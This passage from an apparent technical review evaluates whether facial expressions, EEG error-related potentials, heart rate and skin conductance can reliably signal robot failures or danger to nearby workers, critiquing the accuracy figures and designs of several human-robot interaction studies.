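The baseline's scores for the two classes, 0.892 and 0.113, imply that it recognised 4 of the 43 control recordings, labelled the other 39 as failures, and missed 24 of the 283 real failures. It therefore gave an alarm for 91.5 per cent of failures and 90.7 per cent of controls. The likelihood ratio is 1.01, so an alarm from this model is practically no evidence of a failure.

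The organisers also measured how soon a model gave its first correct answer on a failure clip. The baseline needed 8.8 per cent of the clip on average, or about 1.4 seconds of a typical recording. A low figure does not necessarily mean that a model detects failures quickly, because the label "failure" covers the whole clip, including the part before anything has gone wrong. A model that nearly always answers "failure" will therefore be right almost from the start.

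In the anticipation track, the baseline had an AUC of 0.564, where 0.5 is chance. The test set contained 180 recordings, 77 of them from viewers who expected a bad outcome. If all 180 were independent, a standard approximation would put the 95 per cent confidence interval between about 0.48 and 0.65. The recordings came from only six people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The result is consistent with the baseline detecting anticipation no better than chance.

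These were deliberately simple baselines, and better models may extract more from the same faces.

### Reading the face from below

Changing the sensor might help where improving the model does not. Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025), in *Why the face?*, used a neckband with two small infrared cameras that point up at the wearer's chin and cheeks. From these images, software reconstructs the whole face as 52 measurements of facial movement, plus three angles for head position. The neckband keeps working when the wearer turns away, whereas the fixed cameras in the live-robot experiments worked less well. To calibrate it, the wearer copies a series of expressions for about five minutes.

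The researchers recruited 30 people and analysed data from 25. They excluded the rest for reasons such as a badly adjusted camera or large earrings that shook in front of it. In a laboratory room, participants watched 30 clips while an ordinary camera recorded them: ten of human failures, ten of robot failures and ten controls. For failure clips, the models used only the video after the moment of failure, which avoids labelling the uneventful opening as a reaction.

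| | Neckband | Ordinary camera |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new people | 65.8% | 60.6% |
| Accuracy after training on 5% of the person's own data | 84.7% | 78.8% |

About 58 per cent of the frames were neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" would have had roughly that accuracy. For new people, accuracy was 8 points above this baseline with the neckband and 3 points above it with the ordinary camera. These figures are also somewhat too high, because the researchers picked the best models by their accuracy on the test data, which a competition with hidden labels prevents.

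The 84.7 per cent figure needs even more caution. Each person supplied about five minutes of usable video, and the model trained on 5 per cent of it, only 15 seconds, which the researchers drew at random from the whole session. If those samples were spread evenly, there would be one roughly every 1.7 seconds, and nearly every moment in the test would lie within a second of one the model had already seen, from the same clip and with the same label. The model could do well by filling the gaps between samples. A fairer test would train it on some clips and test it on others, preferably recorded on another day.

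### Strangers and regular users

Which of the two accuracy figures applies depends on whom the robot meets. A delivery robot on a street meets strangers, who will not put on a neckband or sit through a calibration, so only the results for new people apply to it. A robot arm that works with the same person every day could in principle learn that person's expressions.

Averaged over failure and neutral videos, the neckband models correctly classified 67 per cent of frames for new people and 85 per cent for familiar ones. If each model is equally accurate on both types of video, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of about 2 for a new person and 5.5 for a familiar one. If the robot is unsafe in one window in 1,000, an alarm would raise the probability of danger to about 1 in 500 for the new person and 1 in 180 for the familiar one. Even the higher probability justifies nothing more drastic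 than slowing the robot down.

Calibration is difficult because the model needs examples of the worker's face when something goes wrong. Either someone has to make the arm fail in front of her, or she has to watch clips of failures and the model has to apply what it learns from them at the workbench. Bremers and colleagues suggest that a period of training might be necessary for each new person, and they expect reactions online and in person to differ.

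The competition's test viewers were new, but they watched the same 46 clips as the people in the training data. A model could therefore score well by learning how people typically react to a particular clip over time, or even the light that the clip casts on their faces, without being able to recognise a reaction to an unfamiliar failure. This is a particular concern for the "nothing wrong" category, which is based entirely on six control clips.

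### What a screen leaves out

Showing people recorded failures is inexpensive. Bremers and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour, and most took about an hour. Everyone saw exactly the same failure, which is hard to arrange with a physical robot. Clips are also one of the few ethical ways to study reactions to serious accidents, because they can show events that nobody would stage next to a volunteer, such as a person crashing a lawnmower, one of the examples from the neckband study.

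But the viewers are in no danger. Someone at home may laugh when a robot topples over, but presumably wouldn't if it were toppling towards her. A model trained on amused faces could then disregard real fear because it is unlike the training data. A viewer also has no reason to step back or pull her hand away, and a webcam pointed at her face would miss much of the movement if she did.

*Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025) builds on the way people shift from confusion to frustration as one robot keeps failing. Separate clips cannot show this shift, because a viewer who sees a drone crash and then a stranger drop something has not watched either of them fail repeatedly.

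The recordings also contain few examples of people reacting strongly to something other than a failure. Such reactions caused every false alarm in the 2022 study by Stiber and colleagues. Bremers and colleagues acknowledge that a model would need examples of them to learn to distinguish them from reactions to failures.

Some of the labelling problems could be fixed without new recordings. In the 2026 labels, everyone who watched a failure counts as having reacted to it, even though some viewers' faces never moved. But the original survey included a question after every clip about whether the task had succeeded. The answers would at least separate viewers who missed the failure from those who noticed it but showed no reaction.

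The Bad Idea labels are harder to fix because they record what viewers expect to happen, while a robot needs to predict what will actually happen. Suppose a model identified viewers' predictions correctly 60 per cent of the time, and those predictions were right 75 per cent of the time (an invented figure). If the two kinds of error were independent, the model would be right about the outcome only 55 per cent of the time: 0.6 × 0.75 when both are right, plus 0.4 × 0.25 when the two errors cancel out. The researchers also deliberately included some "surprisingly bad" endings, for which even a perfect reading of the viewer's face would give the robot the wrong prediction.

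None of these labels separates dangerous failures from harmless ones. A robot that falls over in an empty room and one that falls towards a child would both count as failures. Researchers could sort the 40 existing failure clips by whether anyone might have been hurt, and check whether viewers' expressions differed between the two groups. If the expressions did not differ even on average, a monitor trained on these recordings could not be expected to recognise danger.

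## Brain recordings of people who notice a robot's error

The people who talked with the Furhat robot noticed hundreds of its mistakes, but neither software nor human raters could reliably detect those mistakes from the participants' faces. Brain recordings might have revealed more. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and it can detect people's involuntary responses to errors. A monitor that used these responses would not need a worker to frown, speak or pull her hand away.

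### The error-related potential

When someone perceives an error, the voltage at the scalp changes in a characteristic way for about half a second. Researchers call this an error-related potential. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reports that it was first described in the early 1990s, in people who made mistakes in tasks that required a choice. About 80 milliseconds after a mistake, the voltage dipped over the front and centre of the scalp. A larger positive peak followed farther back, 200 to 500 milliseconds after the mistake.

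In experiments with robots, the dip comes later, roughly 200 to 350 ms after the error, presumably because people must first see or feel what the robot has done. When they make an error themselves, they can compare their movement with the intended one almost at once.

The response measures only a few microvolts, and the brain's other activity can hide it. Averaging many trials makes it visible, because the unrelated activity differs each time and mostly cancels. The remaining noise shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. If the background fluctuates by 10 microvolts, an average over 100 errors leaves about 1 microvolt of noise, and a 5-microvolt peak is easy to see. But a monitor has to detect the response from a single error, when the same peak is half the size of the noise.

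Classifiers cope with this by combining many electrodes and many moments. The method in Kim and Kirchner (2023), *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, is typical of the approach:

1. The software cuts out the recording from 0.1 seconds before an event to 1 second after it, and keeps only slow changes in voltage (up to 12 cycles per second).
2. It combines the signals from 64 electrodes into seven mixtures, weighted to make the response to errors stand out from the noise.
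3. It expands these to 14 channels and calculates how much each one varies and how each pair varies together, which gives 14 × 15 / 2, or 105, numbers.
4. A classifier trained on labelled examples uses the 105 numbers to decide between "error" and "no error".

### Known moments and continuous recordings

The first of these steps requires knowing when the event occurred. In an experiment, the program that makes the robot err also records the time of the error. Researchers use the term "time-locked" for detection that relies on such a record. As with the gaze recordings, a monitor at a workbench would not have one.

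A monitor must therefore classify a window that moves along the recording. Pan, Zander and Klug (2024), in *Advancing passive BCIs*, tested a brain-computer interface that fetched new data every 40 ms, or 90,000 windows an hour. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them would make 900 errors an hour. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so the errors would come in bursts and there would be fewer separate alarms. Even so, Kueper, Chari and colleagues (2024), in *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors*, warn that continuous detection often produces many false alarms when people work with a system for a long time.

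A compromise is possible when the robot makes decisions at known moments. DelPreto, Salazar-Gomez and colleagues combined time-locked detection of error-related potentials with continuous detection of hand gestures from muscle signals. A supervisor watched a robot choose where to drill, and software could check the supervisor's brain activity just after each choice. The same arrangement could catch an arm that picks up the wrong bracket, but not a gripper that drifts towards someone's hand mid-movement.

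The brain classifier in that system was right only about 54 per cent of the time in a test with two people. The robot still ended up at the correct target in 97.3 per cent of cases. The supervisors presumably made most of the corrections with deliberate gestures.

### Thirteen laboratory studies

That 54 per cent is the lowest average accuracy in the review by Achanccaray and colleagues. They searched four databases in October 2025 and included 13 studies of error-related potentials in human-robot collaboration, all done in laboratories. The highest figure, 87.2 per cent, comes from a task in which a robot arm learned what a person's gestures meant. The review left out papers that only developed classifiers, so the range is a better guide to working applications than to the best decoding achieved.

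Most of the studies made the robot err in 20 to 35 per cent of trials, so a classifier that always output "no error" would be right 65 to 80 per cent of the time. Without separate figures for missed errors and false alarms, it is hard to tell how much better a result such as the 78.6 per cent from a smart wheelchair study is. Errors would also be much rarer in a workplace. A rare error might well provoke a stronger response because it is more surprising, but the classifier would have far more uneventful time in which to raise false alarms.

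Detection errors do less damage when a robot uses the signal to learn than when it uses it to trigger an emergency stop, because learning can correct for a misread response over later trials, while a stop may depend on a single response. In a guessing game with a humanoid robot, software detected error-related potentials with about 82 per cent accuracy and used them to adapt the robot's gaze to its partner. The partners' correct guesses rose from 33 per cent to between 70 and 90 per cent within 10 to 40 trials.

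### Crushes, drops and unexpected movements

In *Feasibility of detecting potential emergencies in symbiotic human-robot collaboration*, Buerkle, Bamber and colleagues (2021) tested whether EEG could trigger such a stop. They argue that people who assemble parts with a robot need both hands, so they may not be able to reach a stop button. Twenty-one people worked through ten assembly tasks with a robot arm while wearing a mobile headset with 14 electrodes. The arm sometimes dropped the workpiece, crushed it against the table or made an unexpected movement.

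These events come closer to physical danger than a misplaced puzzle piece, although the arm crushed only a workpiece. The researchers first used a wavelet transform, which separates a signal into brief waves of different lengths, and counted the peaks. A decision tree then used those counts to classify each stretch of the recording. They report high accuracies, and 250 ms worked best among the window lengths they compared.

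The full delay would be longer than 250 ms, because the brain response takes a few hundred milliseconds to develop, and the software and brakes add further delay. The researchers classified the recordings after the experiment, so the results do not show how well a live stop would work.

The brain responses to the three kinds of emergency were very similar, so one classifier can detect them all, but the responses do little to help the robot choose between stopping and backing away. Achanccaray and colleagues note that the participants, unlike real operators, had no experience with robots, and that experience influences the brain's response to an emergency. Buerkle and colleagues propose the method as an addition to existing safety systems, which fits the cautious policy described earlier.

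### Errors that people feel

People who wear a robot may feel an error without seeing it. To study this, Kueper and colleagues fitted eight healthy students with a motorised brace (an orthosis) on the right elbow. A participant started each movement with a light push and then relaxed while the brace bent or straightened the arm. In six of every 30 movements, the brace reversed direction for 250 ms before continuing. The participants looked at a cross on the wall and squeezed a ball in the left hand whenever they felt an error. They noticed 471 of 480 errors and squeezed the ball by mistake only five times.

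Two teams then tried to find the same errors in the participants' brain activity:

| Test | People | Errors detected | Uneventful movements without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kirchner, time-locked | 8 | 95.9% | 99.2% |
| Pan and colleagues, time-locked | 8 | 83.1% | 96.7% |
| Pan and colleagues, live and continuous | 1 | 60% (12 of 20) | 98.3% (118 of 120) |

Kim and Kirchner detected between 89 and 100 per cent of errors for each person from single trials. They left out trials in which the participant had responded wrongly, so these figures apply only to errors that people had noticed.

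The classifier might have detected participants preparing to squeeze the ball as well as perceiving an error. Kim and Kirchner checked this with small additional tests. One participant repeated the experiment without squeezing the ball, and a classifier trained on the new recordings did just as well. For another participant, they reused the classifier from the original experiment. When that person did not squeeze, it detected every error but gave false alarms in 17 per cent of uneventful movements. When the person waited about 4.5 seconds before squeezing, it detected only 53 per cent of errors. The effect of the hand movement remains unclear because the results were mixed and each test involved only one person.

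The brain response may also not have been specific to errors. In the one participant whose recordings Kueper and colleagues examined, the error-related potential was largely hidden by a P300, a positive peak that follows rare events relevant to a person's task. Kim and Kirchner found clearer error-related potentials in some of the other participants. But the brace never did anything that was both rare and correct, so the experiment could not separate responses to errors from responses to unusual events. If the classifier relies on responses to unusual events, it may also raise an alarm when the robot does something helpful for the first time.

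### From recordings to a live test

The live test was part of a competition in 2023, which Pan and colleagues won. As a rehearsal, their software scanned recordings from all eight participants and found 58 of 96 errors. This task was made easier because each recording was known to contain six errors, so the software could pick the six most likely moments. In the live test, it had to identify errors as the data arrived.

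The live test used the participant with the best time-locked results of the eight. For this person, the software had detected 93.5 per cent of errors when it was given the time window to check. In the live test three months later, without recalibration, it detected 60 per cent, varying between two and four errors out of five per run. The detection rate was the same in the runs with and without squeezing, which is some evidence that the classifier did not depend on the hand movement.

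At about seven seconds per movement, two false alarms in 120 movements is roughly one every seven minutes, or about 70 in an eight-hour shift. The competition also did not count any alarms between movements.

The software needed about 0.8 seconds of data after an error to recognise it, during which an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 20 cm. Stiber and colleagues' system for faces and speech took nearly ten times as long, although the errors it had to detect were less abrupt. The participants took about 0.75 seconds to squeeze the ball and missed only 2 per cent of the errors, so the EEG system was no faster than squeezing the ball and much less reliable. It makes more sense for people whose hands are full or who cannot move them. Even then, it depends on the person feeling the error, so it would not work in a case like that of the man who broke his heel in an exoskeleton.

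For a robot that someone wears, a simpler sensor may work as well as EEG. In *Neuro-cognitive assessment of intentional control methods for a soft elbow exosuit* (Tacca, Nassour and colleagues, 2022), five people steered a cursor by moving an arm inside an inflatable sleeve. At random moments, the sleeve made an error by giving unnecessary help or withdrawing its support. A classifier using EEG from 32 electrodes was right 76.6 per cent of the time, while one using only elbow speed, which motion sensors in the sleeve could measure, was right 77.5 per cent of the time. One using muscle signals was right 68.7 per cent of the time. Since about 30 per cent of the events were errors, always answering "no error" would have scored about 70 per cent.

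### Busy and bored workers

A worker at a bench is usually thinking about something other than the robot. John, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction of cognitive conflict during unexpected robot behavior*, asked 24 people to guide an industrial arm to a target while doing mental arithmetic. The sums ranged in difficulty from single-digit to three-digit numbers. In a third of the movements, the arm unexpectedly stopped before it reached the target.

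Both the negative and the positive peak became smaller as the sums got harder. John and colleagues interpret this as reduced awareness of the error. Another possible explanation is that the sudden stop felt gentler, because participants moved the arm more slowly and pushed it with less force when the sums were harder. Greater force was associated with larger peaks. The screen also turned black at each unexpected stop, so it is unlikely that many participants missed it altogether.

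A weaker response is harder for the monitor to detect, whether the worker missed the error or was just less surprised by it. If a difficult task lowered detection from 90 to 60 per cent in the earlier invented example, the likelihood ratio of silence would rise from about 0.11 to 0.42, making silence much weaker evidence of safety.

Having too little to do can also weaken the signal. In a study by Fuji and Natsume that Achanccaray and colleagues review, people explored a large virtual maze with a robot that asked them for directions and took a wrong turn in 30 per cent of trials. Some participants became bored in the second half, and their error-related potentials shrank. After a worker has watched the same robot arm pass 500 brackets, her brain signals may therefore reveal errors less reliably than they did in the morning, at a time when she is also less likely to step in herself.

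John and colleagues suggest a way to allow for this. They trained a neural network to predict the size of a person's response from the two seconds of EEG before the error. A robot could use this prediction to slow down or keep farther away when its partner seems unlikely to respond. They made their predictions from recordings, so it is not yet clear whether a robot could use them during work.

### Training robots on decoded brain signals

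A robot could also learn from brain responses over many attempts, without having to react to each response in time. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*) applied this idea to reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Their simulated robot arm had to pick up a can on a cluttered table and put it down elsewhere without hitting the other objects.

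The brain signals were real, but they came from an earlier experiment by Ehrlich and Cheng, in which 12 people watched a robot that sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Nobody watched the simulated arm. During training, the software replayed the old recordings, and a classifier estimated the probability that each one contained a response to an error. The arm received a higher reward when that probability was low:

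brain reward = 1 − probability of an error response

The software combined this with rewards for completing the task and penalties for collisions. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts. An arm trained without the brain reward never succeeded, while one trained with a detailed reward designed by engineers succeeded in 54 per cent. The classifier was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time for most of the 12 people, and the arm made progress even with the weaker classifiers.

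These results show that a learning algorithm can use a noisy reward of this kind, but not that people's brain responses would teach an arm to keep its distance from obstacles. That would require error responses to follow bad movements, and the paper does not explain how the software matched old recordings to the simulated arm's new movements. If it chose error recordings whenever the arm came too close to something, then bad movements were identified by the simulator rather than by a person. If it chose them regardless of the movement, the feedback contained no information about the arm's behaviour. A comparison with shuffled recordings would help distinguish these possibilities.

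A follow-up, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings and examined how much weight to give them. The reward was now:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − probability of an error response)

If the classifier puts the probability of an error at 0.8 and α is 0.3, the arm loses 0.09 points. A probability of 0.5 has no effect.

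| Weight of the brain signal (α) | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.86 |

A moderate weight improved the success rate and a heavy one reduced it. The earlier study, which calculated the reward differently, had instead found the best results at its heaviest weight, 0.7. The follow-up's figures hardly support its conclusion that small to moderate weights reduced collisions. Collisions increased at weights of 0.1 and 0.2, and they varied so much between runs (with standard deviations of 9 to 16) that none of the differences is convincing. At 0.5 the arm had the fewest collisions and the fewest successes. Kim and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, and suggest that such heavy weighting might be useful where safety matters more than speed.

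### Headsets, calibration and movement

The orthosis recordings show how much the conditions for laboratory EEG differ from those in a workplace. Attaching the electrodes for brain and muscle signals took one to two hours, and a whole session lasted nearly five hours on average. Although participants had to stand still, Kueper and colleagues discarded and replaced eight recordings, four of them because of electrical noise or artefacts, such as those from clenched teeth and head movements. A person who bends over a bench, talks and looks around would produce such artefacts all day.

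One response to this problem is lighter equipment. Achanccaray and colleagues consider wireless headsets necessary for safety. John and colleagues used one while people moved a robot arm, but they cleaned the recordings afterwards with methods that a live monitor could not apply in the same way. *Real-Time Detection of Robot Failures by Monitoring Operator's Brain Activity*, a thesis from the University of Tartu, tested a consumer-grade headset live. Ten people watched a simulated robot, which the system halted when it detected an error-related potential. The system detected 53 per cent of the malfunctions and raised no alarm in 98 per cent of the other cases. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 26, which would raise a 1-in-1,000 chance of a malfunction to only 2.6 per cent.

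Calibration may be less of an obstacle than it first appears. Pan and colleagues' classifier still worked after three months, at least for one person. Kim and colleagues trained each classifier on 11 people and applied it to the twelfth, so a new worker might be able to start with a classifier trained on other people's recordings and improve it later with her own. The time-locked accuracy of such classifiers does not show how many false alarms they would give over a shift.

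Movement is harder to deal with. Pan and colleagues' software discards any window in which the voltage range is too large. In the rehearsal, this filter raised the number of detected errors from 47 to 58 out of 96, because noise no longer displaced real responses from the six most likely moments. Pan and colleagues set the limit one standard deviation above the average range for error trials. If the ranges follow a bell curve, the filter would also discard about one in six of those error trials.

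Those trials came from people who stood still and felt a harmless tug at the elbow. A worker who jerks her head back from a robot arm could easily exceed the limit, and the filter would then discard the window that contained her response. The robot should treat such a window as missing data, keep its existing precautions and use a camera or motion sensor to detect the jerk.

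## Heart rate, skin response and self-reported safety

A wristband or two finger electrodes are much easier to wear through a shift than an EEG headset. These sensors record slower responses to alarm, such as sweating and changes in heart rate, which people cannot easily fake. Researchers have mostly used these signals to estimate how safe a person feels near a robot. Such an estimate helps a monitor detect danger only if people tend to feel less safe when they are in more danger.

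### What the signals measure

Psychologists often describe an emotion by its valence (how pleasant it is) and its arousal (how strong it is). Terror and delight can have the same arousal and opposite valence. In *Safety for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kulić (2005) used three signals to estimate valence and arousal while a person sat facing a moving robot arm.

| Signal | Method | Typical response time | Other causes |
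|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | A small current between two fingers, which sweat makes stronger | About 2 s | Heat, muscle effort |
| Heart rate | Electrodes that detect each beat | Several beats | Fitness, posture, physical and mental effort |
| Frown muscle activity | Electrodes above the eyebrow | A fraction of a second | Concentration |

Heart rate often slows briefly when something catches a person's attention and rises with stronger arousal. Sudden movement also disturbs the recording. When Kulić's participants flinched, their muscles produced electrical noise that the software counted as extra heartbeats, so she discarded any reading more than 30 beats per minute above the running average. Like the EEG filter, this rule removes data just when the person reacts most strongly.

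Some measures need much longer recordings. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026), in which a humanoid guides older people as they walk under four contact conditions, averages heart rate over 30 seconds. A robot arm moving at 0.25 m/s would travel 7.5 m in that time. Walking itself raises heart rate, so comparing the four conditions with each other is fairer than comparing them with rest.

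Skin conductance and heart rate mainly reflect arousal, which has many causes besides fear. In *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Contact-Rich Physical Human–Robot Interaction Under Varying Environmental Conditions*, Chen, Wang and Deng (2026) had 12 people guide a robot arm along a corrugated surface in rooms at 18, 24 and 30 °C. Between 18 and 24 °C, skin conductance rose by about 1.3 standard deviations, even though the robot behaved the same way throughout. Tracing accuracy, muscle effort and mental workload did not change significantly. Each temperature was tested on a separate day, so differences in how the electrodes sat on the skin may have contributed to the rise.

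Mental effort can also raise heart rate. *Human-centered industry 5.0 technologies for occupational risk reduction*, a review, describes a study in which people doing two tasks at once made far more errors and their heart rate reached about 101 beats per minute. Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction*, note that muscle contraction affects the skin response, which makes it hard to use when a person and a robot work on something together. A worker who lifts a heavy casting in a warm workshop may therefore produce much the same readings as one who is afraid of a robot arm.

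### The danger index

Kulić, who also published this work with her colleague Croft, began with a measure of danger that needed no information about the person's feelings. Her danger index multiplies three factors, which she calculated for the point on each part of the arm closest to the person:

danger index = distance factor × speed factor × inertia factor

distance factor = [(1/s − 1/D_max) / (1/D_min − 1/D_max)]²

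speed factor = [(v − V_min) / (V_max − V_min)]²

inertia factor = I / I_max

Here, s is the distance to the person, v is the speed of approach and I is the arm's effective inertia at that point. The distance factor is 0 beyond D_max and reaches 1 at D_min, the smallest acceptable distance. In one experiment, the distance limits were 0.6 and 1.0 m, the speed limits were −0.5 and 0.5 m/s, and the inertia factor was fixed at 1. With these settings, an arm 0.7 m away and approaching at 0.25 m/s has a distance factor of 0.41, a speed factor of 0.56 and a danger index of 0.23. When the index exceeded 0.3, the software abandoned the planned path and moved the arm away from the person.

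Because the factors multiply, a heavy arm far from anyone scores zero. Adding them would have triggered evasive movements whenever one factor was high.

Kulić then multiplied the index by two further numbers, one for the direction of the person's head and one for their estimated arousal. Each ranges from about 1 to 3. The head multiplier is:

1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−0.2(θ − 30)))

where θ is the angle in degrees between the person's face and the robot. It is about 1 for someone facing the arm, 2 at 30 degrees and 3 at 60 degrees. If the person in the example turns 60 degrees away, the index rises from 0.23 to 0.70 and the arm retreats. The arousal multiplier has the same shape, rising from about 1 at an arousal of 0.3 to about 3 at 0.7.

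This policy is cautious in the sense used earlier, because neither multiplier falls below 1, so a calm person can never make the robot less cautious. But the robot does not respond to a person's alarm when the physical index is zero, because even tripling the index leaves it at zero. For example, it would not respond to a worker who jumps back from a tipping shelf and lands 1.2 m from the arm.

### What the arousal estimate added

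To test the arousal estimate, Kulić had 36 people each watch a robot arm make 12 movements, which covered every combination of two tasks, two path-planning methods and three speeds. After each movement, participants rated their anxiety, calm and surprise from 1 to 5. The software combined the three signals using simple rules, such as "if skin conductance is high, arousal is high".

Skin conductance responded in all 36 people. Heart rate slowed in ten and sped up in only three. The frown muscle, which was supposed to indicate whether a feeling was pleasant or unpleasant, did not respond reliably to the robot's movements even when people reported high anxiety. It was more active afterwards, while they were thinking about their ratings and saying them aloud, so a monitor that relied on it could have registered concentration as distress.

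Participants reported a strong response after 146 of the 432 movements. The software rated arousal as high in 69 per cent of these and in 26 per cent of the other 286, so a high rating had a likelihood ratio of 2.7 for a strong response. Its likelihood ratio for real danger is unknown because the experiment did not include deliberately dangerous movements.

Estimated arousal correlated more closely with the arm's speed (0.66) than with reported anxiety (0.54). After adjusting for speed, the correlation between estimated arousal and anxiety is only about 0.19, as calculated from the published correlations. Most of the information about anxiety that the electrodes provided in this experiment was therefore available from the arm's speed, which a robot's control system already has.

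In a demonstration with one person, the arm slowed and stopped when the person's arousal rose, then finished its task more slowly. The response came about two seconds after the arm began to move. In the larger experiment, the fastest reach towards a participant and back took 3.8 seconds, so the arm would have covered roughly the whole approach in two seconds.

Rubagotti and colleagues report that Kulić and Croft later trained separate statistical models for each user, which could estimate valence as well as arousal. Kulić and Croft also found that the signals were easier to interpret with information about the person's attention, because arousal might have nothing to do with the robot.

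### Predicting how safe people say they feel

In *Do you feel safe with your robot?*, Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2022) tried to predict ratings of perceived safety directly. Twenty-seven young adults played a quiz with Pepper, a 120 cm humanoid with a tablet on its chest. The researchers made the robot behave in five different ways and asked the participants for ratings after each.

| What the robot did | Mean perceived safety, out of 5 |
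|---|---|
| Ran the quiz normally | 3.70 |
| Announced an error, went still, then approached with an alarm sound | 3.54 |
| Responded to every answer with dissatisfaction | 3.34 |
| Came within about 0.6 m and repeatedly demanded answers | 2.97 |
| Failed to respond to speech and marked correct answers wrong | 2.90 |

The broken speech recognition lowered the safety ratings most, while the sudden approach, the behaviour most like a physical hazard, did not lower them significantly. The questionnaire may partly explain this, because it asked whether people felt in control and whether the robot seemed reliable, as well as whether it seemed threatening or scary. People who are not afraid of a robot will still rate it as unreliable if it cannot understand them.

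A wristband recorded skin conductance and the intervals between heartbeats. For each person, the researchers labelled each of the five conditions as high in perceived safety if its rating was above that person's average, and low otherwise. Their best classifier predicted the label correctly 79 per cent of the time from the wristband data and 57 per cent from facial expressions. The camera filmed from a corner of the room, which put facial expressions at somewhat of a disadvantage in this comparison.

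The 79 per cent figure probably overstates how well a monitor would perform in real use. Akalin and colleagues dropped 11 of the 27 participants because of poor signals, even though everyone was sitting down. They held back a quarter of the data for testing, but do not report excluding the people in it from the training data. Each measurement also covered at least a minute, so neighbouring ones overlapped heavily. The classifier could therefore have interpolated between training samples, as the neckband model could.

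Average heart rate was highest during the normal quiz, when people felt safest. That condition always came first, and the researchers suggest that the novelty wore off afterwards. A monitor that treated a fast heartbeat as a sign of fear would have wrongly rated the normal quiz as the most frightening condition.

Larger datasets should make fairer tests possible. Bussolan, Baraldo and colleagues (2025), in *MultiPhysio-HRC*, recorded heart, skin, breathing, muscle and brain signals from 55 people during mental tests and virtual-reality games. On a second day, 42 of them took apart e-bike batteries, first by hand and then with a robot arm. Participants also filled in questionnaires on anxiety and workload after each task. Researchers can train a model on some of these people and test it on the rest. But the questionnaires describe whole tasks, so a model trained on them might learn which tasks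 are stressful without learning which movement of the arm caused the stress.

### What makes a robot feel safe

Questionnaires remain the usual way to measure perceived safety. *Understanding Workers' Well-Being and Cognitive Load in Human-Cobot Collaboration*, a review of 46 studies, found that only six used heart rate variability and five used skin conductance.

The questionnaires differ in what they measure. The best-known example in Rubagotti and colleagues' survey of 114 papers is the Godspeed series. On its safety scale, people place themselves between pairs of words such as "anxious" and "relaxed". The Robotic Social Attributes Scale uses words such as "dangerous" and "scary", but also "awkward" and "strange", to measure discomfort. The Negative Attitude towards Robots Scale covers people's opinions of robots in general, so its score may depend little on the robot in front of them.

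A few researchers have instead given participants a joystick or handheld dial to report their feelings during the interaction. This shows which movement bothered them, but it occupies a hand that a worker would need for the job.

In the survey's studies of industrial arms, people felt safer when the robot was slow, far away, small and predictable. Arai and colleagues measured skin conductance and concluded that a robot should stay at least 2 m away and move no faster than 0.5 m/s to avoid causing mental strain. Warning people before each movement also helped. Pollak and colleagues found that people's heart rates were lower when they started each of the robot's operations themselves.

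Feelings of safety varied from person to person. Koert and colleagues tested a method that adjusts the timing of a robot arm's movements to the person nearby, and one group of participants felt safe with it while another felt unsafe. In the quiz experiment, people who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, felt less safe (a correlation of −0.56).

### Fitting a safety formula to people's ratings

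The exponent ρ in the safety index introduced at the start of this report allows for such differences. Pandey and colleagues estimated ρ for 61 people in a simulated medical evacuation. Thirty-one played casualties whom a mobile robot collected and carried away, and 30 stood by as it passed. In some trials the robot drove itself at 0.3 or 0.75 m/s, and in others a hidden operator steered it at 0.5 m/s. Each person took part in two trials of each kind.

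After every trial, participants rated how safe they had felt at different stages. For each person, the researchers then chose the value of ρ that made the index fit the ratings best, by minimising:

sum of (reported safety − safety index)²

| | Bystanders | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ρ | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Overall safety rating, out of 7 | 5.46 | 4.23 |
| Correlation between overall rating and fitted index | 0.45 | 0.51 |

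At a distance and speed where the index would be 0.5 with ρ set to 1, it is 0.51 for the average bystander and 0.82 for the average casualty. Pandey and colleagues interpret the casualties' lower ρ as a sign that they tolerated closeness better and felt safer, but the casualties' own ratings were lower than the bystanders'. Their ρ is probably low because the robot had to come close to pick them up, and at such a short distance the formula produces even a moderate safety score only if ρ is low. On this reading, ρ describes how much closeness a person accepts in a given role, and a low value doesn't mean that they feel safe.

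The results for repeated exposure also conflict. The casualties' average self-reported safety rating rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5 between the first and second trials, but the fitted index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. The researchers conclude from the index that exposure made people feel less safe. If each person had a single ρ for both trials, as the method suggests, the index could fall only because the robot's measured distance or speed had changed.

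The correlations of about 0.5 mean that the index accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in overall ratings, after the researchers had fitted it to other ratings from the same people. They did the fitting after the experiment and never used the personal values to control the robot, so it is not yet known whether a robot that adjusted its distance to a person's ρ would make that person feel safer.

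### Does felt safety track physical safety?

Felt and physical safety overlap most where speed and distance matter. A faster robot arm hits harder, a closer one leaves less time to stop, and people dislike both. But a scene monitor already measures speed and distance, so a person's unease adds information only when it reflects something else, which is where felt and physical safety diverge.

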